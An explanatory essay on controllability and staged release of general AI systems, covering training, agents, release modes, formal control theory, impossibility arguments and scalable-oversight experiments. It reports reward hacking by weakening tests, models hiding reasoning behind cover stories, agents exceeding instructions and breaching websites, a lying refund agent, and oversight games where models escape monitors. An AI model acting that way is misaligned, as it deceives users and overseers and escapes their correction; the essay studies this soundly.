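# Controllability of general AI systems and staged release

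## What a general AI system is and what it means to release one

A general AI system is a trained model, with the software around it, that can do a wide and open-ended range of tasks. The *International AI safety report 2025* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) gives the examples of writing, coding, translating languages and generating images. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, does all four. Older AI products mostly did one job each, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk standards date from that time. A general AI system is controllable if people can set, limit, correct and stop what it does, even once a great many others are using it. Staged release means releasing a system in steps, each to a larger group or with fewer limits, with a decision between steps.

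### Models, weights and training

A model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a prediction. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. A training procedure finds the weights; nobody writes them by hand. This makes the system harder to control, because engineers have no line of code they can read to see why it refused one request and granted another, or to check that it will refuse the next.

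According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), development runs through several stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system in use, and pretraining is often the stage that takes the most computing power. In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model assigns a probability to every candidate token, and the penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to lower the penalty, then repeats the process on more text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline to answer them.

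Developers then fine-tune the base model on selected examples and feedback. Reinforcement learning is the part of this training that matters most for control. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

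If the score doesn't capture what the researchers wanted, a model can do well on it without behaving as they hoped, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains for lay readers. For example, if a coding exercise gives a reward when all the tests pass, a model can get the reward by repairing the program or by quietly weakening the tests. More capable systems also get better at gaming the score in this way, and may bypass safety guardrails where that raises it, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios.

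The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that work done after pretraining now accounts for a growing share of the gains in ability. Some gains come from letting a model use more computing power when it produces output, which often means writing out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* defines this chain of thought as "the intermediate steps a model generates internally while working toward an answer". It can contain things that the final answer leaves out, so a person or a second program reading it might catch a bad plan before the system acts on it. It is uncertain how long this check will remain possible. Mills's sources, all unnamed, described unreleased models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story in its place.

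### Tools and agents

A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when developers put it in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a goal and a list of actions it can request, such as opening a web page or sending an email. The model writes a request, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops the loop. An agent's mistake may therefore be an action already taken, such as sending an email, rather than a bad paragraph that a chatbot's user may or may not believe.

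OpenAI's dots, personal agents introduced in September 2026, show how much an ordinary consumer product can now do on its own. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot is always on and acts without a prompt. It watches the user's email and calendar for changes and can browse the web on its own remote computer. If the user allows it, a dot can sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords. It can also make payments, but the user must confirm each one.

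That confirmation step is in the software around the model, not in the weights, so the same weights can be fairly harmless in one product and risky in another, depending on which tools and permissions come with them. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier systems (the most advanced general ones) depend on context, prompting, tool integrations and the other systems they interact with. A test of the model alone can miss much of what the finished product can do.

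### What "release" can mean

A developer can let outsiders use a model in several ways, and they differ in how much the developer can still do afterwards.

With a chat service, the developer runs the model on its own computers and people use it through an app or a website. The developer can filter what users send and what the model returns, suspend an account, or quickly replace the model for everyone.

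An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its output. A bank might use one to build its customer help desk. The developer keeps the weights and can cut off access, but the bank writes the instructions and decides which tools to attach. The developer may know very little about the people using the help desk. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said its API handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute. At about three-quarters of a word per token, it would take about 45 million people, reading without a break, to keep up.

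A developer can also release a model as downloadable weights, usually known as open weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, study it and train it further, including in ways that remove its refusals. The developer does not see this use, and no one can recall the copies. Researchers and small firms benefit from that freedom, but serious faults are harder to deal with. A developer can withdraw a faulty hosted model the same day, but once the weights are published it can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

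Whether a model has been "released" is therefore hard to answer with a yes or no. OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol available for professional use and for building into other products on 17 November 2026, according to Exame, and began adding a conversational version of Sol to ChatGPT six days later. A developer may also deploy a model only to its own staff, and that internal deployment carries risks too.

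### Who has a hand in control

The developer has the most control, since it trains the model and decides whether and how to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a dangerous capability requires. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

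Business customers and users have less control than the developer and work within what it offers them. A business customer can narrow a system to its own purpose and withhold tools. Users choose what to connect and what to confirm. Default settings matter a lot. Mediasat reports that OpenAI switched dots on by default in the workspaces of its large corporate customers, so an employer that doesn't want them has to act.

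Regulators act from outside the company, and courts can too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in late 2026 after the company's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a count that no court has yet assessed.

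Outside evaluators have a smaller role. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) that give them access to internal models and, when an assessment requires it, to training data, source code and monitoring systems. They can find faults and publish them, but nothing in ITPro's account suggests that they can stop a release. They have this access because OpenAI granted it, under political pressure that the company acknowledges.

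The public has the least direct say. Someone who has never opened an AI account can still get a fraudulent email that a chatbot wrote, or own a website that an agent breaks into. They gave no consent and have no settings to change. They have influence only through elections, courts, the press and regulators acting on their behalf.

### Misuse and misaligned conduct

Control can fail because a person misuses the system or because the system is misaligned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, names both as dangers to guard against when releasing a model to customers.

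Misuse is harm that a person causes with a system that does what it is asked. For example, a swindler asks a chatbot for a polite message, in the style of a well-known bank, that tells customers to confirm their account details, and the chatbot writes it. The bank's own security team might ask for the same text to train its staff, so the wording of a request is often not enough to decide whether to grant it. Misuse can also bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI describes a case in which an adversary uses a model's outputs to train a second model with the same hacking skills, which then helps with attacks that the original would have refused.

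Misaligned conduct is behaviour by the system that neither its developer nor its user intended. Suppose an honest user asks an agent to get a refund for a parcel that came two days late, and the agent gets it by telling the shop that the parcel never came. The request was reasonable, and the user did not intend the agent to lie. Such behaviour would be expected from training that rewarded refunds without checking how the agent got them. Real cases have been more serious. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some instances by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

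The two failures need different remedies. Identity checks and account bans can catch the swindler but not the lying agent, because its user has done nothing wrong. Tighter permissions, or a person who approves each outgoing message, would catch the agent but barely slow the swindler, who approves of everything the system writes for him. Making the system perfectly obedient would fix the agent's lying but make the swindling worse. A system that is safe to release widely has to refuse some of its users while never overruling the people entitled to correct it, and training one model to do both is a good part of the technical difficulty.

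### Three properties at once

Developers want a product that has general ability, stays reliably under human control and is widely released, but achieving all three is much harder than achieving any two.

A pocket calculator is both controlled and widely released. Anyone can own one without supervision because it only does arithmetic. A general system can be kept under a fair degree of control in a sealed laboratory, on computers with no outside connection, where a few trained people read every output before it leaves the room. There are few people to watch and few channels to guard, but the control is imperfect because it depends on the seal holding and the staff staying alert. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A developer could also publish the weights of an unrestricted general system for anyone to download. This fully achieves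 general ability and wide release, but the developer loses control at the first download.

The third property is hard to add for fairly clear reasons. The calculator is easy to control because someone can list everything it does, but no one can write such a list for a system with general ability. Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems to be immature, and find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The laboratory is manageable because a handful of people can watch everything, which is no longer possible after wide release.

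OpenAI stated on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to Mediasat. The weekly figure was 100 million in November 2023, according to company disclosures compiled by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). It has therefore grown twelvefold in about three years. These figures come from OpenAI and don't include other developers' products.

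At this scale, rare events happen regularly. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million wants to do serious harm in a given week. That would be 1,200 people every week. Or suppose that each user has one conversation a week and the system misbehaves badly in one conversation out of ten million. That would be 120 bad conversations a week, but a tester who ran 10,000 random conversations before release would have had about one chance in a thousand of seeing even one. Real testers do better than random sampling because they look for failures, but they can test only the situations they think of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder.

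The three properties may still be compatible, since each comes in degrees and actual products give up some of each. A dot can browse the whole web for its user but cannot spend money without a click. In 2025 several companies faced a harder version of this tradeoff when they could not rule out, through testing, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. Whether that was prudent depends on how well those safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them and how much harm results when they fail.

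Developers are releasing some frontier models and holding others back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, seven weeks after it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mills's sources, both OpenAI and Anthropic also have far more powerful models that they have not released, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

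## What counts as control

People can control a system and still let it make many of the decisions. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) distinguishes four levels of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, nobody gives an order, and the car drives to the gym because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

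Each grade moves one more decision from the passenger to the car: when and where to stop, then what the passenger meant, and finally what is good for the passenger. More judgement prevents accidents in which the car follows the order literally and a lorry hits it from behind, but it also gives the car more chances to guess wrong. Suppose the passenger wants to stop because they have smelled smoke. Under aligned control, the car might assume they need a toilet and drive ten kilometres to reach one, even though it could have stopped on the hard shoulder.

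Yampolskiy writes that the "AI is in control" once control is fully delegated, so that end of the scale is human control in name only. He considers both ends unsafe, because people give malicious and contradictory orders, and machines that decide everything leave people without a say. This is part of his argument that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled.

A designer doesn't have to pick one grade of control for everything, though. OpenAI's dots are close to delegated control in most of what they do, but not for payments. Explicit control is probably right for a stop button on an agent that is deleting files, but not for a command to stop a car on a motorway.

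### The engineering definition

Control engineers have a stricter definition. They describe a system by its state, a list of numbers that is enough, together with the future inputs, to predict what the system will do. A system is controllable if inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time.

The simplest systems to analyse are linear ones that move in steps:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

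Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of n numbers, and u(k) is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes where the input enters. The test for controllability is the rank condition of Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-American engineer. The system is controllable exactly when the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, placed side by side, form a matrix of rank n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions. B gives the directions in which an input can push the state immediately, AB gives the directions in which that push acts one step later, and so on. If these directions span the whole space of states, the inputs can bring the system to any state.

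Take two rooms, with an air conditioner in the first and a bank of computers in the second. Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of degrees by which each room is above its target. The first room loses a tenth of its excess every hour. The second gains a tenth, because the computers run hotter as the room warms:

x₁(k+1) = 0.9 x₁(k) + u(k)
x₂(k+1) = 1.1 x₂(k)

The input reaches only the first room, so B = (1, 0) and AB = (0.9, 0). These vectors point in the same direction, so the matrix [B AB] has rank 1 instead of 2 and the system is not controllable. The air conditioner cannot stop an excess of one degree in the computer room from growing to 2.6 degrees in ten hours.

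Suppose a vent between the rooms adds half of the first room's excess to the second room every hour, so that x₂(k+1) = 0.5 x₁(k) + 1.1 x₂(k). AB becomes (0.9, 0.5), the rank is 2, and the same air conditioner can steer both rooms. If the first room is on target and the second is one degree too warm, cooling the first by 2.42 degrees and warming it by 2.178 an hour later brings both rooms exactly to target after two hours. Another remedy, given in lecture notes from the University of Texas at Arlington (UTA), is to add control inputs, which here would mean a second air conditioner.

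Even for rooms, the definition is limited, because it allows inputs of any size and does not require the system to stay where the inputs put it. Some textbooks use "controllable" in a weaker sense, to mean that inputs can bring a system to zero, and call the full property "reachability". Lecture notes from Purdue University describe a rank-1 system that always comes to rest at zero, even with no input, although no input can set its second variable to a chosen value. Being able to bring a system to rest, which is all an off switch provides, is therefore weaker than being able to direct it.

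### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Nobody can apply Kalman's matrix test to a language model, because language models are far from linear. Researchers have instead adapted his question, asking which outputs some prompt can produce from a given starting text.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) call this collection of outputs the reachable set. They treat the text so far as the state and a short prompt as the input. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of examples if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of them, some prompt of k tokens or fewer produces the target output. To estimate ε, they took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from the Wikitext dataset. For each passage, they used search algorithms to look for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the model output a chosen next token.

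When the target was the token that actually came next, the search succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time on all three models tested. For the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely, it succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole likelihood ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46 per cent. Yet some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. These models are now small and old, and controlling one token is much less than controlling a conversation or several hours of work by an agent.

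Kalman's definition also requires that the goal be reachable from every start. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) test a similar condition. In their main experiment, an outcome counts as controllable if it can be reached from at least 90 per cent of starting texts. A simulated user asks for a story with a given formality score between 0 and 1, a separate program scores the story, and the user reports the score and asks again, for up to five turns. Without worked examples in the request, none of the three small models tested could cover the whole scale. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the requested score, even though the feedback included both that score and the actual one.

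Larger models did only somewhat better. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality. Image models had trouble counting. When asked for a specific number of objects from 0 to 20, the best model was typically off by 3.5. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends on the model, the task and the starting prompt.

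A model may be able to produce an output that its users can't get out of it, and tests that replace users with search algorithms or scripted feedback can miss this. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem by asking people to make a model reproduce something it had already produced. Across ten image models and 554 goal images, raters found 60 per cent of the attempts unsatisfactory. People's fifth attempt beat their first only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In a smaller test with five language models and 118 rewritten headlines, raters were very satisfied 17 per cent of the time. When people chose among suggested images instead of rewording their prompts, they improved on their first attempt by more than twice as much.

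Steering one attribute can also disturb others. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,048 rewriting goals that combined reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and measured the distance between the requested and delivered text. The median error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.770 for random choices. Much of the error came from unrequested changes, which persisted in larger and newer models. Further training on the task reduced the error but did not eliminate these side effects.

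The experiments show that a model's skill is poor evidence of how precisely people can direct it. They don't directly concern danger, since an overly formal story is harmless. Refusing a request also requires much coarser control than hitting a formality score of 0.3.

"Controllability" can also refer to a model's control over itself, which could be confused with human control over the model. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models can adjust their own internal activity when asked. It reports scores from 0.059 to 0.538 across 25 models, with no link to size. A model with a high score might even be harder for people to control if they rely on reading that internal activity.

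### Eliciting an output and ruling one out

A user who wants a poem needs only one prompt that works, so the poem just has to be in the model's reachable set. A developer who wants nobody to get instructions for a nerve agent needs every prompt to fail, which means the reachable set must contain no such instructions. A single successful prompt would prove that the developer's requirement isn't met, but even a million failed prompts wouldn't prove that it is, because an untried prompt could still work.

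For Falcon-7b, the search succeeded on 46 per cent of targets. A better search or a longer prompt might have succeeded on the other 54 per cent, so Bhargava and colleagues treat their experiments as a lower bound on what is reachable. They also warn that an output's low probability does not guarantee that it is excluded.

Showing that an output is out of reach requires a proof, and the paper's proof covers a single self-attention layer, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. If the fixed text pushes some part of the layer's output off target by more than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can cancel the push. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the numerical representations of the prompt's tokens. This limit is for one layer, whereas a full model stacks many such layers with other operations between them, and it loosens with every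 token added to the prompt.

Sampling can give a statistical guarantee instead. Cheng and colleagues prove that if outputs fall into N classes, testers who draw at least N samples and at least log(δ/N) / log(1−p) will, with confidence 1−δ, see every class that occurs with probability p or more. With two classes, safe and unsafe, and 95 per cent confidence, catching a failure that happens once in a hundred conversations takes 368 samples, and catching one that happens once in ten million takes about 37 million. The guarantee also holds only for the mix of prompts the testers sampled, and an attacker can choose others.

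A system that its users could control perfectly, in Kalman's sense, would be dangerous, because they could steer it into any state, including forbidden ones. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) likewise notes, in its survey of earlier research, that attackers can exploit controllability. Restricting the states a system can reach has a drawback, though. Vafa and colleagues found that restricting the range of images a model could produce made it easier to steer but left it able to produce less.

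### Alignment, containment, oversight and corrigibility

Researchers have not used "control" and "alignment" consistently. One definition that Yampolskiy collects describes AI control as "ensuring that AI systems try to do the right thing", which most people would now call alignment. The example of the agent that got a refund by lying to a shop helps separate the terms.

Alignment concerns a system's aims. An aligned agent would not lie, because its aims match what its user intends. Yampolskiy quotes a formal version by Worley: a system is aligned with a person over a set of options if, whenever the person ranks option y at least as high as option x, the system does too. The condition is loose, since a system indifferent between all options satisfies it. It also doesn't require the system to respond to inputs. A system could share its user's preferences today and be impossible to redirect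 if those preferences change or turn out to have been described badly.

Containment limits what the system can do, whatever its goals. The refund agent might be able to draft messages but not send them. Yampolskiy classes restricted environments as "capability control", along with shut-off mechanisms and trip wires, and contrasts them with "motivational control", which tries to design a system with no motivation to cause harm. He reports broad agreement that capability control could only be a temporary measure against a superintelligence. Containment would work well for the refund agent, but it would remove a good part of the agent's usefulness.

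Oversight requires that people can both see what the system is doing and step in. For example, someone reads the agent's message to the shop before it goes out. A related engineering concept, observability, is whether a system's outputs are enough to work out its internal state. An overseer who sees only the final message may not learn that the agent knew the parcel had arrived.

Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction. When the user tells a corrigible agent to withdraw the false claim, the agent does so and doesn't file another under a different order number. It may still have lied in the first place. Corrigibility makes mistakes easier to repair, but only if somebody notices them.

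Control comes from some combination of these. People can have a good deal of control over a badly aligned system if it is tightly contained, and very little over a well-aligned system that no longer takes instructions. The second case might go better for a while, but it depends on the system having been right from the start.

### Three test cases

A system can obey every order and still act faster than anyone can follow. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a second and its operator needs 20 seconds to notice a problem and type an order. The agent stops as soon as the order arrives, but by then it has taken another 1,000 actions. On Yampolskiy's scale, this is a pure case of explicit control. It also seems to pass the engineering test, since a "finite time" can be any length.

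Whether the system is really controllable depends on what its state includes. If the state includes the outside world, the system is not controllable, because no input leads from "email sent" back to "email not sent", although the operator still controls what the agent does next. Slowing the whole agent down to human speed would fix this but destroy most of its value. Holding back only the actions that no one can undo, until a person approves them, would lose much less of that value.

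**A system that can be switched off while copies run elsewhere** is like the two rooms without a vent. The switch stops one copy but has no effect on the other, so the rank is 1. Whoever holds the switch controls one installation, which is useful, but not the system as a whole.

A developer's ability to stop a system depends on whether its inputs reach every copy, not on how many copies there are. A developer may run thousands of copies of a hosted model at once and still be able to stop them all, but its inputs do not reach every copy run from downloaded weights. Any claim that people can stop a system has to specify which copies it covers.

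A developer may control a system that the public does not. The formal definitions don't capture this distinction, because they include an input u but don't specify who chooses it. The system is under human control in every technical sense, so someone who calls it out of control is technically mistaken, but may well be right that the wrong people are in charge.

Giving everyone the controls wouldn't solve this. Yampolskiy writes, "If a random user is allowed to control AI you are not controlling it." If the public acts through a regulator or a court instead, its control is only as good as the developer's, because even a regulator with full legal powers over the developer can't stop a model that the developer can't stop.

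### A working definition

The three cases turn on time, on which copies the controls reach, and on who holds them, and a bare statement that a system is "under control" leaves all of that out. A usable definition has to name it:

*A person or body controls a general AI system, in respect of a stated kind of behaviour and stated copies of the system, if it can set, limit, correct and stop that behaviour by stated means, in time to prevent the harm at issue, and with a stated reliability that holds even when users or the system itself work against it. The system is controllable to the extent that such means exist.*

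For a dot's payments, the controller is the user, the behaviour is spending money, and the means is the confirmation click before the money leaves. The reliability is the share of unwanted payments that the click stops. To measure it, testers would have to include some users who click without reading and some web pages built to fool the agent.

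## The argument that general AI cannot be controlled

Some researchers think that no amount of engineering will bring the most capable AI systems under reliable human control, partly for mathematical reasons. The best known is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for "100% Safe AI", and that safer AI is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

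Yampolskiy's claim is about the hardest case, a superintelligence (a system far more able than any person in practically every field) that keeps rewriting itself. He chose this case because anyone who solved it could also handle the easier ones. But even if nobody can control such a system, somebody might still control a bank's help-desk agent. Yampolskiy leaves most easier cases for later work, and he accepts that a program that only plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

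The argument has four premises. The first three give separate reasons why control must be imperfect, and the fourth is that imperfect control is not enough.

### Premise 1: No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will cause harm

The ideal safety test would be a program that takes any other program and its input and correctly determines whether running it will harm people. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no such test can exist.

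The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a halting checker existed, a programmer could write a contrary program that takes any program's text and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, looping for ever if the answer is yes and stopping if the answer is no. When the contrary program is given its own text, either answer from the checker is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

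Alfonseca and colleagues show that a harm checker would also be a halting checker:

1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) correctly answers, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D harms people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. T can't hurt anyone by itself, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
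4. So the answer that Harm gives about HaltHarm also settles whether T halts. No program can settle that for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To judge whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has remained unproven for more than two centuries.

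Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an agent stays within its refund limit. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a hundred lines, which anyone can check.

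These theorems are about checkers that have to handle all programs. To apply them to a single AI system, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, which makes judging that one machine as hard as judging every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, rejects this assumption. Engineers routinely predict some of what particular programs will do, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also, in principle, build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

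A controller can also refuse to run any program it cannot prove safe, which means blocking many harmless programs too. The theorems allow this. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that the halting result does not rule out correct answers for some inputs. No checker can always finish, block every harmful program and pass every harmless one, so the cautious controller gives up on passing every harmless one.

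How much this reduces the system's usefulness depends on the task. Suppose the refund agent writes small scripts to do its work. A controller could verify a script that goes through a fixed list of orders once and pays out at most 50 euros on each. It would have to refuse a script that downloads a tool from the internet and runs it, even if the tool is harmless, and probably one that bargains with a shop's agent until they agree. The more open-ended the work, the more of it the controller refuses, and open-ended work is the main reason to want a general system. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) describes the same choice between restricting what programs can express and accepting that no checker can govern all of them.

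Alfonseca and colleagues reply that the problems for which people would want a superintelligence, such as epidemics and climate change, rule out such restrictions. They write that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs, and they give train scheduling as an example. CSER points to a verified operating system as a more impressive success. CSER has the stronger logical argument here, but engineers can design an operating system to make it easier to verify, whereas a model's weights come from a training procedure. The cautious controller also needs a precise definition of harm. A cap of 50 euros is easy to define, but "does not hurt anyone" is not, and the impossibility proof starts from the assumption that such a definition exists.

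According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), Melo and colleagues hold that the halting problem might be avoided by checking every possible run, since real computers have finite memory and a developer can stop any program after an hour. The paper gives two replies. First, checking a single finite system is possible in principle but can take impossibly long. A program with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Second, a safety certificate does not carry over when a system modifies itself, because no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version will still be safe.

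He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and so is no longer general, can have a lasting certificate. That rules out automatic renewal. A developer could still freeze each version, examine it afresh and refuse any update it can't verify, although this would be slow and expensive.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) makes the difficulty more concrete with an update that is an improvement exactly when the checker rejects it. It also proves that no program can always find an improvement when one exists. However, the update only causes a cautious checker to miss an improvement.

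### Premise 2: A controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law that a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to cancel. The law applies to any regulator, from a thermostat to a government.

The number of possibilities can be measured in bits, with each extra bit doubling it. Suppose a system can disturb its surroundings in 1,024 ways (10 bits), its controller has 64 responses (6 bits), and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The controller must then use at least one response for 16 or more disturbances, which lead to at least 16 different outcomes. In bits, this minimum is 10 − 6 = 4. No way of choosing among the 64 responses can reduce the number of possible outcomes below 16, and holding the outcome to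 a single value would take 1,024 responses.

A controller also needs information about the disturbances it responds to. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, lists a related result that a controller can reduce its uncertainty about a system's state only by using information it has observed from that system. If the controller with 64 responses receives only 3 bits of information, it can distinguish only eight situations. At least one of these covers 128 or more disturbances, so at least 128 outcomes remain. The survey classes Ashby's law as proven "under perfect information and infinite speed", conditions that no human overseer meets, so real controllers should do worse than the best case the law allows.

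But people can cut the system's options instead of adding to the controller's. Suppose the 10 bits are ten permissions that an agent can use or leave unused, such as sending email, spending money or running code. Withdrawing four of them leaves 6 bits, or 64 combinations, which the controller's 64 responses can in principle match. This again makes the system less useful, since the other 960 combinations probably included some that the user wanted.

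The law also concerns the number of outcomes, regardless of whether they are good or bad. If all 16 remaining outcomes are harmless, the controller has succeeded. One response, such as cutting the power, can also sometimes cancel many disturbances at once. This violates the assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

A defender of the premise can reply that nobody knows the full list of a general system's options. Withdrawing four permissions removes 4 bits only if the agent can't get the same effects some other way, for instance by persuading a person to send the email. Wide release adds variety too, because every user brings new requests. This is a serious reply, but it depends on how capable systems behave in practice and does not follow from Ashby's law.

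Yampolskiy relies on a second result from the study of regulators, the Good Regulator Theorem, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He argues that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one. But Brcic and Yampolskiy note in their survey that the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. This weakens the argument, because a regulator that is merely good enough doesn't have to be a model of the system.

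### Premise 3: A weaker overseer cannot check a stronger system

People could get more variety by using trusted AI systems as monitors, but the systems they trust most may well be weaker than the ones that need monitoring. Von Wendt and Ellen, summarizing Yampolskiy's paper mostly in his own words, write that less intelligent agents "can't permanently control more intelligent agents". No theorem establishes this, but there are some relevant measurements.

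In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters who defend opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and another inspects the code. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor.

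The researchers scored every model with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard wins 50 per cent of the time against a Houdini with the same rating, and about 9 per cent of the time against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They then fitted lines to show how both ratings rise with general ability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

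They used these lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24 per cent of the time, but both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage at equal general ability, oversight succeeds 50 per cent of the time with one step and 58 per cent with two. Dividing the gap appears to help only when the overseer starts with an advantage.

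With the best number of steps, the projected success rate at a gap of 400 points was 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. The rate for Debate is close to the 50 per cent that a judge would get by tossing a coin. The rates fell further as the overseen system got stronger.

These figures are projections from fitted lines, and the actual trends may not stay linear. In the Backdoor Code games that the researchers actually ran, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50 per cent against the weakest Guards. The models were also prompted to play a role, and a model with a real goal of escaping might do better or worse. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that overseers will improve as fast as the models they oversee.

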